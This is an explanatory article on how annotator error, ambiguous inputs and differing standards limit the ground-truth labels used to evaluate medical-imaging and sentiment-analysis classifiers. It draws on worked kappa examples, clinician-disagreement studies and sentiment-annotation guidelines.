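# Human error and label ambiguity as limits on ground truth in evaluating AI for medicine and sentiment analysis

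## What does "ground truth" mean when people supply the labels?

Ground truth is the label that evaluators treat as correct when they score a prediction. Developers usually test an AI classifier before anyone relies on it, whether it looks for pneumonia on chest X-rays or decides if a film review is favourable. They run it on inputs they kept out of its training and report how often its outputs match the ground truth. In medicine and in sentiment analysis (the automatic classification of the opinion or feeling in a text), the ground truth usually comes from people. These annotators, who may be radiologists or students paid to read reviews, do not always give the same input the same label.

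The reference standard is the procedure that produces the ground truth. Keeping the two terms separate is helpful because one patient can have different ground truths under different standards, though *Deep learning workflow in radiology*, a primer, treats them as synonyms. The primer's possible standards include histopathology (examining tissue under a microscope), follow-up examinations, a different kind of scan, the patient's later course, and expert readers. *Simplified Artificial Intelligence Terminology for Pathologists* similarly distinguishes a "gold standard", the most accurate information available, from a ground truth that often substitutes for it because follow-up and molecular tests are costly.

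### One X-ray and one review

*CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019) presents a dataset of 224,316 chest X-rays from Stanford Hospital. Eight board-certified radiologists each read all 500 examinations in the test set and marked every finding as present, uncertain likely, uncertain unlikely, or absent. The team then converted these answers to yes or no, counting "uncertain likely" as yes and "uncertain unlikely" as no. The majority vote of five radiologists became the ground truth, and the team compared the model's performance with that of the other three.

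One X-ray in the paper shows an enlarged heart and opacities in both lungs, which a board-certified radiologist interpreted as most consistent with pulmonary oedema, a build-up of fluid. The model gave oedema a probability of 0.824, which counts as a yes if the cut-off is 0.5. Two other radiologists had answered "absent" or "uncertain unlikely", and the paper counts them as mistaken. If, hypothetically, a panel of five had split three to two in favour of oedema, one changed vote would have made the model wrong and the two radiologists right, even though the image was the same. Two of the five radiologists who set the ground truth for the test set were chosen at random, so chance partly determined whose opinions counted as truth and whose were marked against it.

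Here is an invented film review: "The leads are wonderful together and I laughed more than I expected. Then the last forty minutes undo nearly all of it." Asked whether it is positive or negative, three of five readers choose positive and two choose negative. The majority label, the one most annotators chose, is therefore positive. A model that outputs "negative" loses as much credit as it would for calling a rave review negative. A soft label would instead record the split as 60% positive and 40% negative.

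Some projects settle disagreements through adjudication, either by discussion or by asking another expert. In the fracture-detection protocol *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence-assisted image analysis on the diagnostic accuracy*, for example, X-rays on which two radiologists disagree go to a third, senior radiologist. In *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) treat the adjudicator's label as one more expert opinion, because a different adjudicator might have decided otherwise.

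### Three sources of disagreement

Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, separates errors, which come from things like lapses of attention, from cases where more than one answer is plausible. Those cases arise because the input is ambiguous or because annotators hold different standards.

An annotation error is a label that its annotator would withdraw on careful review, or that a later fact refutes. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) lists carelessness, misunderstood instructions and faults in the labelling interface as typical causes. One of the five readers may have stopped after the first sentence of the review, or clicked the wrong button. *VariErr NLI* (2024), a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, applies a similar test in practice. Its annotators explained each label in writing, then judged in a later round whether their own and their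 colleagues' explanations made sense.

An input is inherently ambiguous when its content does not settle which label is right. The invented review is ambiguous because it never gives an overall verdict. In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) use the remark "Oh, that's just perfect", which could be praise or sarcasm. In their illustration, two annotators judge whether it is offensive, and each answers differently on different occasions. In *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, a study of skin conditions, Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023) argue that more annotators, more training or a better labelling tool can reduce the uncertainty that the labelling process adds, but generally not the uncertainty that comes from having only a photograph to go on.

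Annotators can also apply different but defensible standards. Chew and colleagues imagine two people judging the sentence "You're being ridiculous." One always calls it offensive, the other never does, and both stand by their answers later. Gitau (2026) argues in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* that when two haematologists disagree about whether a borderline cell is a plasma cell, neither is simply wrong, because they apply slightly different versions of a shared standard that nobody has fully written down. Their disagreement can matter a good deal to the patient, since a diagnosis of multiple myeloma requires at least 10% clonal plasma cells in the marrow. This argument applies to borderline cells, and a haematologist who overlooks a typical plasma cell is still making a mistake.

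In practice the three sources overlap. *Different Tastes of Entities* (2024) examined disagreements over how to label the names of people, places and organisations in text, and attributed 10.5% of the English sample to annotator error, compared with 41.5% of the Danish and 67.2% of the Bavarian. Those shares depend partly on the written guidelines. When a sentence mentions a supermarket chain as a destination, annotators may label it a location or an organisation. The study classed that disagreement as an error in Bavarian but would have attributed it to a change of guidelines in English. Repeated labelling also does not fully separate the sources. The survey *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) cites a finding that annotators gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time across four language tasks. Some of those inconsistencies are presumably slips, and others may come from texts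 that support both readings.

### A hidden fact or a judgement

Stutz and colleagues describe the medical case in four steps. A patient has a true condition, y\*, which nobody observes directly. It produces an observation x, such as a photograph or a scan. Experts look at x and supply annotations b₁ to b_R, and some rule, often a majority vote, combines these into a single label y. Evaluators then score the model against y as though it were y\*. A later biopsy, a more detailed scan, or the patient's recovery sometimes reveals y\* or comes close to doing so.

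Such checks show how much an image can leave out. In *Diagnostic Performance of Different AI Tools for Chest Radiography*, radiologists confirmed 3,573 abnormalities on CT, a cross-sectional scan, then looked for each one on an X-ray taken within two weeks of the CT. They could see 1,981 of them, or 55.4%. An ordinary X-ray projects the whole chest onto one plane, and *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system* cites overlapping anatomy and poor soft-tissue contrast as the reasons an abnormality seen on CT may not show up reliably. If a radiologist answers "no nodule" when a nodule on the CT is invisible on the X-ray, the label describes the X-ray correctly but is an annotation error if it is meant to describe the patient.

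A test therefore has to specify whether its labels describe the image or the disease. *CheXpert* mixes the two. Pneumonia is a clinical diagnosis, but Irvin and colleagues included it as a label intended for images that suggested infection. Their readers worked without patient histories or earlier scans.

Labels based on stronger evidence of a patient's actual condition still have limitations. *Human–machine partnership with artificial intelligence for chest radiograph diagnosis* counted an X-ray as positive for pneumonia only if a radiologist had originally read it that way, the patient had received antibiotics, a later image showed improvement, and the patient had got better. That is much stronger evidence than a vote. But a pneumonia that the original radiologist missed could not qualify as a positive, so the set of 50 X-rays left out some of the cases that radiologists misread. Tissue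 samples do not always settle a diagnosis either. *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025) reports that even histopathology, the accepted gold standard in dermatology, reaches only moderate agreement.

Sentiment analysis has no equivalent of a biopsy. It has only readers' judgements and the author's intention. A star rating posted beside a review gives some evidence of that intention, but a reader can reasonably find a text harsher than its author meant it to be. In Chew and colleagues' notation, item j has a single true label μ_j when annotators are all trying to measure one thing. For tasks such as sentiment, they allow each annotator i a separate truth, μ_ij = μ_j + δ_ij, where δ_ij is that person's stable departure from the common reading. If those departures are large, adding annotators gives a better estimate of which reading is most common in a population,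 but doesn't show that the other readings are mistaken. Chew and colleagues expect most tasks to mix the two situations, and medicine does too. Radiologists are often comfortable with answers like "probably normal", as *Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* points out, but a yes-or-no label forces those answers into one category or the other.

### Measuring agreement

Inter-annotator agreement is how often different annotators give the same input the same label. The simplest version, raw agreement, is the share of inputs on which they match. It has a weakness, which is that two people labelling at random would also match some of the time. Cohen's kappa, a measure for two annotators, corrects for this:

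κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce.

Suppose two readers label 100 film reviews. They agree that 40 are positive and 40 are negative, and they disagree on the remaining 20, with each reader calling 10 of those positive. Raw agreement is 80%. Each reader labels half the reviews positive, so by chance they would both say positive 25% of the time (0.5 × 0.5) and both say negative another 25%. Chance agreement is therefore 50%, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60.

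Suppose two radiologists read 100 scans for a rare disease. Both call 5 positive and 85 negative, and they disagree on the other 10, with each calling 5 of those positive. Raw agreement is higher, at 90%, but kappa is lower. Each radiologist has called 10 scans positive and 90 negative, so chance agreement is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44. Two people who say "negative" nine times in ten will agree on most scans without looking at them. The problem is easier to see in the positive calls, where the radiologists agreed on only 5 of the 15 scans that at least one of them called positive. For the reviews, the corresponding figure is 40 out of 60.

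Published kappas for chest X-rays can be modest. *Key Technology Considerations in Developing and Deploying Machine Learning Models* cites values of 0.24 to 0.63 between readers, depending on the finding. Comparing such figures requires knowing which variant of kappa was used. *Inter- and Intra-Observer Agreement When Using a Diagnostic Labeling Scheme*, in which six radiologists labelled 100 chest X-rays twice, reports Randolph's kappa. This variant fixes chance agreement at one divided by the number of possible labels, so chance agreement with two labels is 50%, whatever the prevalence. By this measure, the scans above would score 0.80 and the reviews would stay at 0.60, reversing their order.

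Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance agreement, and it works with any number of annotators, inputs that some of them skipped, and ordered scales such as star ratings. None of these measures shows that a label is correct, since annotators with the same training can make the same mistake.

### Scoring a prediction

Once a ground truth exists, every yes-or-no prediction falls into one of four cells. *The yield of chest X-ray or ultra-low-dose chest-CT in emergency department patients* gives an example, with radiologists' readings instead of a model's output. The patients had a suspected lung infection but no respiratory symptoms or signs, and the reference standard was the diagnosis on day 28.

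| | Pneumonia on day 28 | No pneumonia on day 28 |
|---|---|---|
| X-ray read as pneumonia | 4 (true positives) | 6 (false positives) |
| X-ray read as clear | 4 (false negatives) | 97 (true negatives) |

Accuracy is the share of predictions that match the ground truth, here 101 of 111, or 91%. Sensitivity, called recall in machine learning, is the share of real cases that the test catches, 4 of 8, or 50%. Specificity is the share of healthy patients whom the test correctly clears, 97 of 103, or 94%. Precision is the share of positive calls that are right, 4 of 10, or 40%. The F1 score combines precision and recall into one number, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is 0.44 here.

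Accuracy makes this test look better than it is. Calling every X-ray clear would have been 93% accurate (103 of 111) while missing every pneumonia. Gitau warns of the same problem with plasma cells, which may make up only 1 to 15% of the cells in a smear. When there are few positives, a single label can also change sensitivity a lot. If the day-28 diagnosis of one missed patient changed to "no pneumonia", sensitivity would rise from 50% to 57%, while accuracy would change by less than one percentage point.

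Tests that use adversarial examples also depend on this label. An adversarial example is an input designed to make a model err, often through a small change meant to leave the correct label the same. Definitions of the term assume an oracle, a source that gives the correct label before and after the change. It is hard to say which label an oracle would give the invented film review, because readers split three to two on it even before any change.

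The other kind concerns human-in-the-loop systems, in which a person reviews, corrects or completes the AI's decisions. Such a system may use deferral, handing a case to a person instead of deciding it. In Gitau's example, a model gives a cell a 52% chance of being a plasma cell and a 48% chance of being a precursor B-cell, another type of marrow cell. Passing the cell to a haematologist may not settle the label, because haematologists themselves disagree about borderline cells.

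## Why do clinicians disagree or make mistakes?

Clinicians disagree about more than borderline plasma cells, and how much they disagree varies a good deal between fields of medicine. *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* cites a study of 60 melanoma cases at three Spanish hospitals in which the average kappa between observers was about 0.5. According to the same paper, clinicians often disagree about ambiguous lung nodules, the grading of prostate tumours and the severity of diabetic eye disease, but tend to agree more about bone fractures. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) cites a 2015 study of breast biopsies by Elmore and colleagues. Pathologists in that study reached 75.3% concordance overall but only 48% on atypia, a category for abnormal cells that fall short of cancer.

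Agreement rates don't explain why the specialists differ. The causes below often occur together, and a single disputed case can involve several of them.

### Missing information

A chest X-ray does not show the patient's temperature, cough or earlier scans. Without that history, a radiologist who sees a hazy patch must guess whether it is infection or fluid, and two radiologists can guess differently without either misreading the image.

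The effect is easier to see when clinicians give reasons for their labels. *OpenMTB-Audit* (Ashrafi, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gave 50 synthetic lung cancer cases to two oncologists with experience of molecular tumour boards, where specialists use a tumour's genetic changes to help choose treatments. Each case included a proposed drug, which the oncologists independently labelled as supported, partially supported, unsupported, or lacking sufficient information. They agreed on 34 of the 50 cases (kappa = 0.553).

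Missing information accounted for seven of the 16 disagreements. In those cases, Oncologist A followed the written definitions, which required knowing the patient's previous treatment and ECOG performance status (a score of how well someone manages daily life). Oncologist B judged the drug on the available molecular evidence. The benchmark classes ten cases as lacking sufficient information, and Oncologist B gave that label to one of them.

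The team chose 30 of the 50 cases because AI systems had disagreed about them, so the sample contains more hard cases than a random one would. This agreement rate is therefore not an estimate for ordinary tumour boards. Oncologist A also matched the benchmark's labels on all 50 cases. In effect, the study compares one oncologist who read the definitions strictly with one who interpreted them more loosely.

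HealthBench is a benchmark in which physicians judge whether an AI system's answer to a health question meets a written criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 of these judgements, made by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, where a case is one question, one answer and one criterion. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases.

Physicians had also classified the questions in 8,526 of the cases through a separate consensus process. The graders disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the question lacked context or had ambiguous wording, compared with 13.2% where it involved no uncertainty (odds ratio 2.55). Disagreement was also higher when a second set of tags marked the question as lacking enough context (35.3%, compared with 25.8% when it had enough). Since other physicians assigned the tags without using these grades, this is fairly good evidence that missing information contributes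 to disagreement.

### Categories cut from a continuum

Clinicians would still disagree about some cases even with a complete record, because the diagnosis needs a boundary where the condition has no natural one. Gitau describes plasma cells as varying continuously from normal to highly abnormal. Their share of the marrow also helps to distinguish myeloma from reactive plasmacytosis, a benign increase in plasma cells. A haematologist therefore has to decide which cells to count, then compare their share of the marrow with the 10% threshold.

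Suppose a haematologist examines 500 cells and counts 48 plasma cells, or 9.6%. A colleague examines the same cells and counts three more borderline cells as plasma cells, which makes 51, or 10.2%. They agree on 497 of the 500 cells, but only the colleague's count is above the 10% threshold.

A haematologist with perfectly consistent standards would still get different counts from different parts of a smear, because each part contains different cells. If a cell type's true share is 10%, the standard error of a 500-cell count is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 500), or about 1.3 percentage points. Counts from roughly 7.4% to 12.6% would not be unusual.

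It is less clear how often this changes a real diagnosis. Gitau writes that expert readers disagree enough to change the diagnosis in a non-trivial proportion of cases, but gives no rate. The only study of reader variability in the essay's references is the one on breast biopsies.

The biopsy figures fit the same explanation. Atypia lies between benign tissue and cancer, so a pathologist can rate a case as either more or less serious, while a clearly benign sample can only be rated as more serious. Pathologists are also inconsistent with themselves, repeating their earlier diagnosis of atypia only 53% of the time in a follow-up study that Borgohain and Mariathas cite.

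### Different thresholds for calling a finding

Two clinicians can see the same lesion, agree on how likely it is to be cancer, and still report it differently. Suppose a radiologist considers a missed cancer k times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, and p is the probability that the lesion is malignant. Calling it benign has an expected cost of p × k, and calling it malignant has an expected cost of 1 − p. The radiologist should call it malignant when

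p > 1 / (1 + k)

The threshold is 10% if k is 9 and 20% if k is 4. A radiologist using the 10% threshold would therefore call a lesion with a 15% chance of being cancer "malignant", while one using the 20% threshold would call it "benign", even though they agree about the image.

*AI calls the bluff* gives an example of a cautious threshold. One radiologist had to distinguish benign breast lesions from triple-negative cancers, which lack the three receptors that many breast cancer drugs target. The radiologist caught about 71% of the cancers but called 25 of 62 benign lesions malignant, for a specificity of about 60%. Average confidence was lowest (2.92) for the benign lesions called malignant and highest (3.59) for the cancers correctly identified. The paper concludes that the radiologist tended to choose "malignant" when in doubt. That is plausible, but one radiologist's results can't show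 how much thresholds vary across the profession.

HealthBench has enough physicians to test whether some are consistently stricter than others. If they were, the identity of the physician would help to predict whether an answer passed, but it accounts for only 2.4% of the variance in the grades. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven outlying physicians, the disagreement rate fell by only 0.06 percentage points. Consistent strictness or leniency is therefore a minor cause of disagreement in that dataset. It may matter more in diagnosis, where clinicians have stronger reasons to err on one side because a missed cancer harms a patient.

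### Overlooked findings

A radiologist who looks for pneumonia on a chest X-ray and finds it may overlook a small nodule near the collarbone, which is an annotation error rather than a difference of opinion.

*Cone Beam CT Features and Oral Radiologist's Decision-making of Arrested Pneumatization* cites estimates that 60–80% of radiologists' errors are perceptual, meaning that the radiologist fails to identify an abnormality that is on the scan. The other 20–40% are cognitive, meaning that the radiologist sees the abnormality but misunderstands or misreports its significance. These estimates cover only errors, so they do not measure how often oversight causes disagreement. Two radiologists may disagree about a borderline opacity that both examined carefully.

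In other studies, it is harder to distinguish misjudging a lesion from overlooking it. In *Diagnostic accuracy and metacognition in dermatology*, medical students, residents and board-certified dermatologists dismissed or overlooked 12% of melanomas across all groups. This figure combines melanomas they examined and judged harmless with those they passed over. Accuracy rose with experience. The board-certified dermatologists were most accurate when they answered quickly, and lost that advantage when they deliberated for longer. They may have deliberated longer because the cases were harder, so the result does not show that answering faster would have made them more accurate.

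### Vague guidelines

Written criteria do not always make clinicians apply the same standard. The DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, sets out criteria for each disorder, but kappas in its field trials ranged from below 0.20 for some of the 23 diagnoses to 0.60–0.79 for others. Borgohain and Mariathas report a kappa of 0.28 for major depression. Phrases such as "most of the day, nearly every day" leave room for interpretation. However, the trials measured test–retest reliability, so some of the disagreement may come from patients who described their symptoms differently on another occasion.

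In the tumour-board study, two oncologists applied the same definitions and disagreed 16 times. Three of the disagreements concerned crizotinib for lung cancers with a ROS1 fusion, a genetic change. One label was based on the drug's approved status and the other on whether it was the best choice. Two more disagreements involved patients with an ECOG score of 3, who are severely limited in daily life. The definitions called for clinical review of such patients, but the competing judgement was that they could tolerate the specific drug. Ashrafi and colleagues suggest that the oncologists may have differed partly in whether they followed the definitions strictly or answered as they would in practice.

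Clearer wording would not have settled all of these cases. The ECOG rule was explicit, but an experienced oncologist had a clinical reason to depart from it. Evaluators can train annotators to follow a rule, but the resulting agreement shows only that they applied it consistently, not that the rule is good medicine.

HealthBench also suggests that the wording of criteria has a limited effect on how much physicians disagree. Borgohain and Mariathas used three language models to classify the wording as factual, procedural or normative (requiring a value judgement). Physicians disagreed more on criteria with more normative wording, but this explained only about 1.2% of the variation in disagreement. The models agreed only moderately on the classification, with a kappa of about 0.43, so the true effect could be larger.

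### Rare and complex cases

Clinicians have fewer examples to draw on when a condition is rare, and an unusual but harmless feature can look like a dangerous one. In arrested pneumatisation of the sphenoid sinus, for example, part of this air space deep in the skull never fills with air. *Cone Beam CT Features and Oral Radiologist's Decision-making of Arrested Pneumatization* explains that the feature can be mistaken for a tumour when it appears on one side only or involves the openings for nerves and blood vessels.

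Experts were less confident when the patient was a child. The paper attributes this to the less distinct bone edges in children and the lower resolution of low-dose scans, but the associations in its statistical model were not significant, so these are only possible explanations.

Hard cases remain a problem even for experienced clinicians. *Impact of Diagnostic Confidence, Perceived Difficulty, and Clinical Experience*, a European study of facial melanoma, suggests that accuracy depended more on how difficult participants found a lesion than on how experienced they were. In the test setting with the best results, participants at two levels of experience correctly diagnosed 79% and 82.6% of the lesions they rated as easy.

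### Confidence on hard cases

If clinicians knew when they were likely to be wrong, evaluators could ask them to flag uncertain labels. Clinicians' confidence is well calibrated if, for example, the answers they give with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. On difficult cases, their confidence can differ widely from their accuracy.

*80% Confidence, Only 37% Success* (Gueta, 2026), an article on the Israeli news site ynet, describes a recent study by researchers at the University of Haifa, the Technion and the Rambam hospital, published in the journal *Radiology*. Twenty-eight radiologists and 50 other clinicians, including orthopaedists and paediatricians, decided whether X-rays of bones showed a tumour or normal bone. After three practice images, they read 48 hospital X-rays of varying difficulty, and the researchers analysed 2,806 decisions. On the hardest X-rays, about 37%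 of the diagnoses were correct, while average confidence was about 80%.

Guessing between two possible answers would have been right about half the time, so an accuracy of 37% means that the hard X-rays led most readers to the wrong answer. A majority vote among such readers would often be wrong too, and a model that gave the correct diagnosis would then be marked wrong. The 37% is less surprising if the researchers defined hard X-rays as the ones most participants got wrong, because low accuracy on them was then inevitable. The high confidence would still be informative, because readers who sensed the difficulty should have been less sure.

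*Exploring confidence in recognizing oral cancer among dentists and dental students* reports a similar pattern. Accuracy fell from 70% on the case participants diagnosed best to 35% on the case they diagnosed worst, but average confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.3 out of 10.

*Effects of deliberate reflection on diagnostic accuracy, confidence and diagnostic calibration* describes earlier research on doctors in which Meyer and colleagues expected both accuracy and confidence to fall as cases became harder, but found that overconfidence grew instead. The paper suggests that this happens because recognising a mistake often takes the same knowledge as avoiding it. It also cites a review by Fischhoff in which warnings, rewards and clear instructions did little to reduce overconfidence.

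Participants in the facial melanoma study were still more likely to be right when they felt sure, and their accuracy on high-confidence cases was similar across four levels of experience, at 75.9% to 79.9%. Confidence can therefore help rank cases by reliability even when clinicians overstate it. It is least helpful for the cases that mislead people, which are also the ones where a second opinion or another scan would be most useful.

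### How much do the causes explain?

The studies above identify causes without showing how much each contributes. Borgohain and Mariathas try to measure this for HealthBench by splitting the variance of the grades, which is how much they vary around their average. Their model treats each grade y, scored 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it does not, as a sum:

y = μ + physician effect + criterion effect + remainder

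Here μ is the average grade, the physician effect measures how lenient a physician is, and the criterion effect measures how easy a criterion is to meet.

| Source of variation in the grades | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 0.0043 | 2.4% |
| Criterion | 0.0286 | 15.8% |
| Remainder | 0.1477 | 81.8% |

Borgohain and Mariathas interpret the remainder as a mixture of pattern noise and occasion noise, terms from Kahneman and colleagues' work on professional judgement. Pattern noise means a physician reacts to a particular case differently from colleagues. Occasion noise means the same physician might grade the same case differently on another day.

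That interpretation attributes too much of the remainder to the physicians. The model has no term for the individual case, so the remainder also includes differences in quality between answers, on which physicians may agree completely. Nearly all cases have two graders, and for two yes-or-no grades the variance within a case is, on average, half the disagreement rate. With 22.5% disagreement, that is about 0.11, almost all of it unrelated to leniency. The remainder in the table is about 0.15. By a rough calculation, then, about 0.04, or a quarter of the remainder, comes from physicians agreeing that some answers were better than others.

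A second analysis avoids this problem by measuring how well different factors predict disagreement itself. The criterion explains only 3.6% to 6.9% of it, depending on the statistical method. Medical specialty adds little. None of 300 comparisons between pairs of specialties showed a significant difference in disagreement after correction for the number of tests. Even the tags for missing information, which clearly affected the odds, explain only about 3.4%. Physicians disagree more when a question lacks context, but they still agree on most such questions and disagree on many well-specified ones.

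Some of the remaining disagreement may be occasion noise, which occurs when the same physician judges the same case differently at different times. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest, based on repeat readings of breast biopsies, that it could account for 20–40% of the remainder. The HealthBench data cannot confirm this because no physician graded the same case twice. Another limitation is that 94.1% of cases had exactly two graders. When the two disagree, there is no way to tell whether one of them made a mistake or whether physicians in general would be evenly split.

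### Does difficulty cause disagreement?

Clinicians seem likely to disagree more about difficult cases, but many studies cannot test this because they use the clinicians' own answers to identify which cases are difficult. If a case counts as difficult because clinicians disagreed about it, difficult cases will show more disagreement by definition.

| Study | What marked a case as difficult | Independent of the answers? |
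|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, uncertainty tags | A separate consensus among physicians about the question | Yes |
| HealthBench, quality of the answer | The share of the same physicians who passed it | No |
| Tumour board, Ashrafi and colleagues | Disagreement among AI systems, for 30 of the 50 cases | Yes |
| Facial melanoma | The rating of the person making the diagnosis | No |
| Oral cancer | The lowest share of correct diagnoses | No |

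The quality analysis in HealthBench is circular because it estimates an answer's quality from the same grades used to measure disagreement. Disagreement was 1.9% for answers that nearly every physician passed and much higher for answers with intermediate pass rates, but an answer that splits two physicians has a 50% pass rate by definition. When Borgohain and Mariathas estimated quality without using the grade in question, the relationship between quality and disagreement remained but explained only about 3% of the variation. Breast atypia raises a milder version of the problem, since the borderline category is itself a pathologist's diagnosis.

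In the tumour-board study, the AI systems' disagreement is independent of the oncologists' labels. However, the paper breaks down the oncologists' agreement by label, not by whether the AI systems had disagreed, so it doesn't show whether the 30 cases on which the systems disagreed were harder for people. The breakdown by label shows that Oncologist B matched the benchmark on 19 of the 20 unsupported proposals but only 15 of the other 30 proposals.

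The uncertainty tags are the best remaining test, and they count against the simple version of the claim. Physicians disagreed on 13.4% of cases where the only uncertainty was genuine medical ambiguity, almost the same as the 13.2% where there was no uncertainty. The odds ratio was 1.01 (95% confidence interval 0.82 to 1.25), so a modest effect in either direction is still possible.

One likely reason is that HealthBench physicians grade answers rather than make diagnoses. Two physicians may be unsure what is wrong with a patient but agree that a good answer should admit the uncertainty, whereas pathologists who must choose between "atypia" and "cancer" cannot agree in this way. The differences across HealthBench's topics fit this explanation. Disagreement was lowest (19.2%) for criteria about hedging and highest (30.0%) for criteria about seeking more context.

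Expert disagreement seems easier to predict for image grading than for written answers. Borgohain and Mariathas cite work by Raghu and colleagues on predicting which cases of diabetic eye disease experts would disagree about. The predictions had an AUC of 0.78, meaning that a randomly chosen disputed case received a higher score than an undisputed one 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For HealthBench, a model that used simple features such as answer length reached only 0.58, and one that used a numerical representation of the full text did no better than chance. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that image difficulty may be a stronger signal in a structured grading task, while disagreement about a written answer may depend on finer points of clinical reasoning.

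## Why do readers disagree about the sentiment of a text?

Two readers often disagree about whether a tweet is positive, negative or neutral, even though they see the same words and, unlike doctors, have no hidden illness to infer. In *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification*, Mozetič, Grčar and Smailović (2016) analysed more than 1.6 million labelled tweets in 13 European languages, some of which had been labelled twice. When two annotators labelled the same English tweet, they chose the same label 67.5% of the time. When one annotator labelled an English tweet twice, the two labels matched 78.2% of the time.

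One annotator chose positive and the other negative in only 3.4% of the English comparisons, so most disagreements were about whether a tweet was neutral.

Careless labelling explains some of the disagreement. One person labelled over 95% of the Spanish tweets, and that person's first and second labels for the same tweets agreed with a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.24. Mozetič and colleagues consider such labels useless for training a classifier. But careful readers disagree too, often because the text is ambiguous or because nobody has told them exactly what to judge.

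### Texts that support more than one label

Mohammad (2016), in *A Practical Guide to Sentiment Annotation*, lists types of sentence that annotators find hard to label. The examples below are invented.

"The hotel breakfast was superb. Our room smelled of drains." Like the film review in the first section, this text mixes praise and criticism without an overall verdict.

The sentence "Great service, as always" could be sincere or sarcastic, and readers differ in how much evidence of sarcasm they need. In *Yor-Sarc* (2026), a dataset of 436 texts in Yorùbá, the three annotators marked 46%, 41% and 31% of the texts as sarcastic. When the researchers questioned them afterwards, all three had recognised the same signs of sarcasm but set different thresholds, much like radiologists who agree on the probability of cancer but report a lesion differently. Readers who agree that a text is sarcastic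 may still disagree about its sentiment. Mohammad points out that people can enjoy mocking something they dislike, so they can be in a positive mood while expressing a negative opinion.

Most people would think "The clinic has had no doctor since March" is bad news, but its author may be complaining or just passing on information. Readers can also judge a fact by their own interests. "The court has upheld the ban on night flights" is good news for people who live near the airport and bad news for the airline.

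Readers can disagree about whether texts like these are neutral or negative, and they have similar trouble separating neutral from positive. In *Mawqif-XT* (2026), a dataset of Arabic tweets, all three annotators agreed on the sentiment of 54% of tweets, and at least two agreed on 94%. The disagreements were mainly about whether a tweet expressed sentiment clearly enough to count as positive or negative.

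Readers can disagree about the sentiment of a text when the writer's intent or the context is unclear. For example, "So he did it again" could express delight or despair, and a reader might need the previous message to tell which. *Exposing Weaknesses in Emotion Recognition in Conversations* (2026) examined utterances on which only two or three of five annotators agreed, and found that the speaker's intent was usually unclear and that unclear context was unusually common. Knowing the subject doesn't always prevent disagreement. In *High prevalence of antagonizing rhetoric in trending topics on Twitter/X* (2026), the two authors, who know German politics well, labelled 1,000 German tweets as antagonising, critical or neither, and agreed on 74.6% of them (kappa = 0.57). When one author saw criticism and the other saw none, the criticism was often implicit and depended on context.

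Readers will probably call "I'm so happy for you both" positive, even if the writer was heartbroken. If the label should record what readers perceive rather than what the author felt, disagreement among readers is part of the correct label. Studies do not always distinguish between the two. Mozetič and colleagues told annotators to estimate the attitude of the tweet's author. Kenyon-Dean, Ahmed and colleagues (2018), in *Sentiment Analysis*, define the goal as finding the author's attitude or emotional state, but later describe the gold standard as the sentiment that other people perceive.

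### Instructions and permitted labels

Two annotators can understand a sentence in the same way and still label its sentiment differently, because an annotator who is asked only "positive, negative or neutral?" has to guess which rule applies. For the sentence "The flood destroyed 400 homes", different rules give different answers. Mohammad proposes a longer questionnaire with separate questions about the author's emotional state, which is "unknown" here, and about how most people regard the thing described, which is "negative". Under the guidelines for a set of tweets in Setswana, a language of South Africa and Botswana, the sentence would be neutral, because they classify factual statements about negative events as neutral and reserve "negative" for explicit evaluation.

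Mohammad also proposes a shorter questionnaire, which asks what kind of language the speaker is using. Besides positive, negative and neither, the options include "sarcasm, ridicule, or mockery" and "positive in part and negative in part". With these options, the hotel and film reviews both have obvious labels, and the five readers who disagreed about the film review might all have chosen the mixed option.

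The shorter questionnaire tells annotators to ignore whether they agree with the speaker and to pick the answer that most people would accept. The second instruction may raise agreement without making any text clearer. A reader who finds the film review negative, but expects others to find it positive, should answer "positive". The label then records the reader's guess about how most people would read the review, and the reader's own reading is not recorded.

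More detailed rules also have drawbacks. Mohammad warns that annotators may not understand long instructions, or may not bother to, and that people on crowdsourcing platforms could struggle to distinguish some of the questions in the longer questionnaire. His paper proposes the two questionnaires but does not measure how much either improves agreement.

Adding a label for ambiguous texts works less well than adding one for mixed texts. Kenyon-Dean and colleagues collected five labels for each of 7,026 tweets and let annotators choose "complicated" when the sentiment was mixed, ambiguous or open to both a positive and a negative reading. Only 62 tweets (0.9%) received that label from a majority, whereas 553 (7.9%) had no majority label. All five annotators chose "complicated" for just one tweet, whose writer found an iPhone big and hard to use but still liked it.

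Readers probably miss ambiguity more easily than mixed sentiment, partly because a mixed text states both opinions, while an ambiguous text can seem clear to each reader. Someone who takes "Great service, as always" as sincere may never notice the sarcastic reading, and so has no reason to call the text complicated. Comparing annotators' labels can show the ambiguity even when none of them reported it.

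The rule for combining labels can also hide disagreement. Kenyon-Dean and colleagues describe the 2017 SemEval competition, which used a five-point scale and averaged the labels when no three annotators agreed. Two "strongly negative" labels, two "strongly positive" and one "neutral" would average to neutral, although four of the five annotators saw strong feeling in the tweet.

### Ambiguous language or tired annotators?

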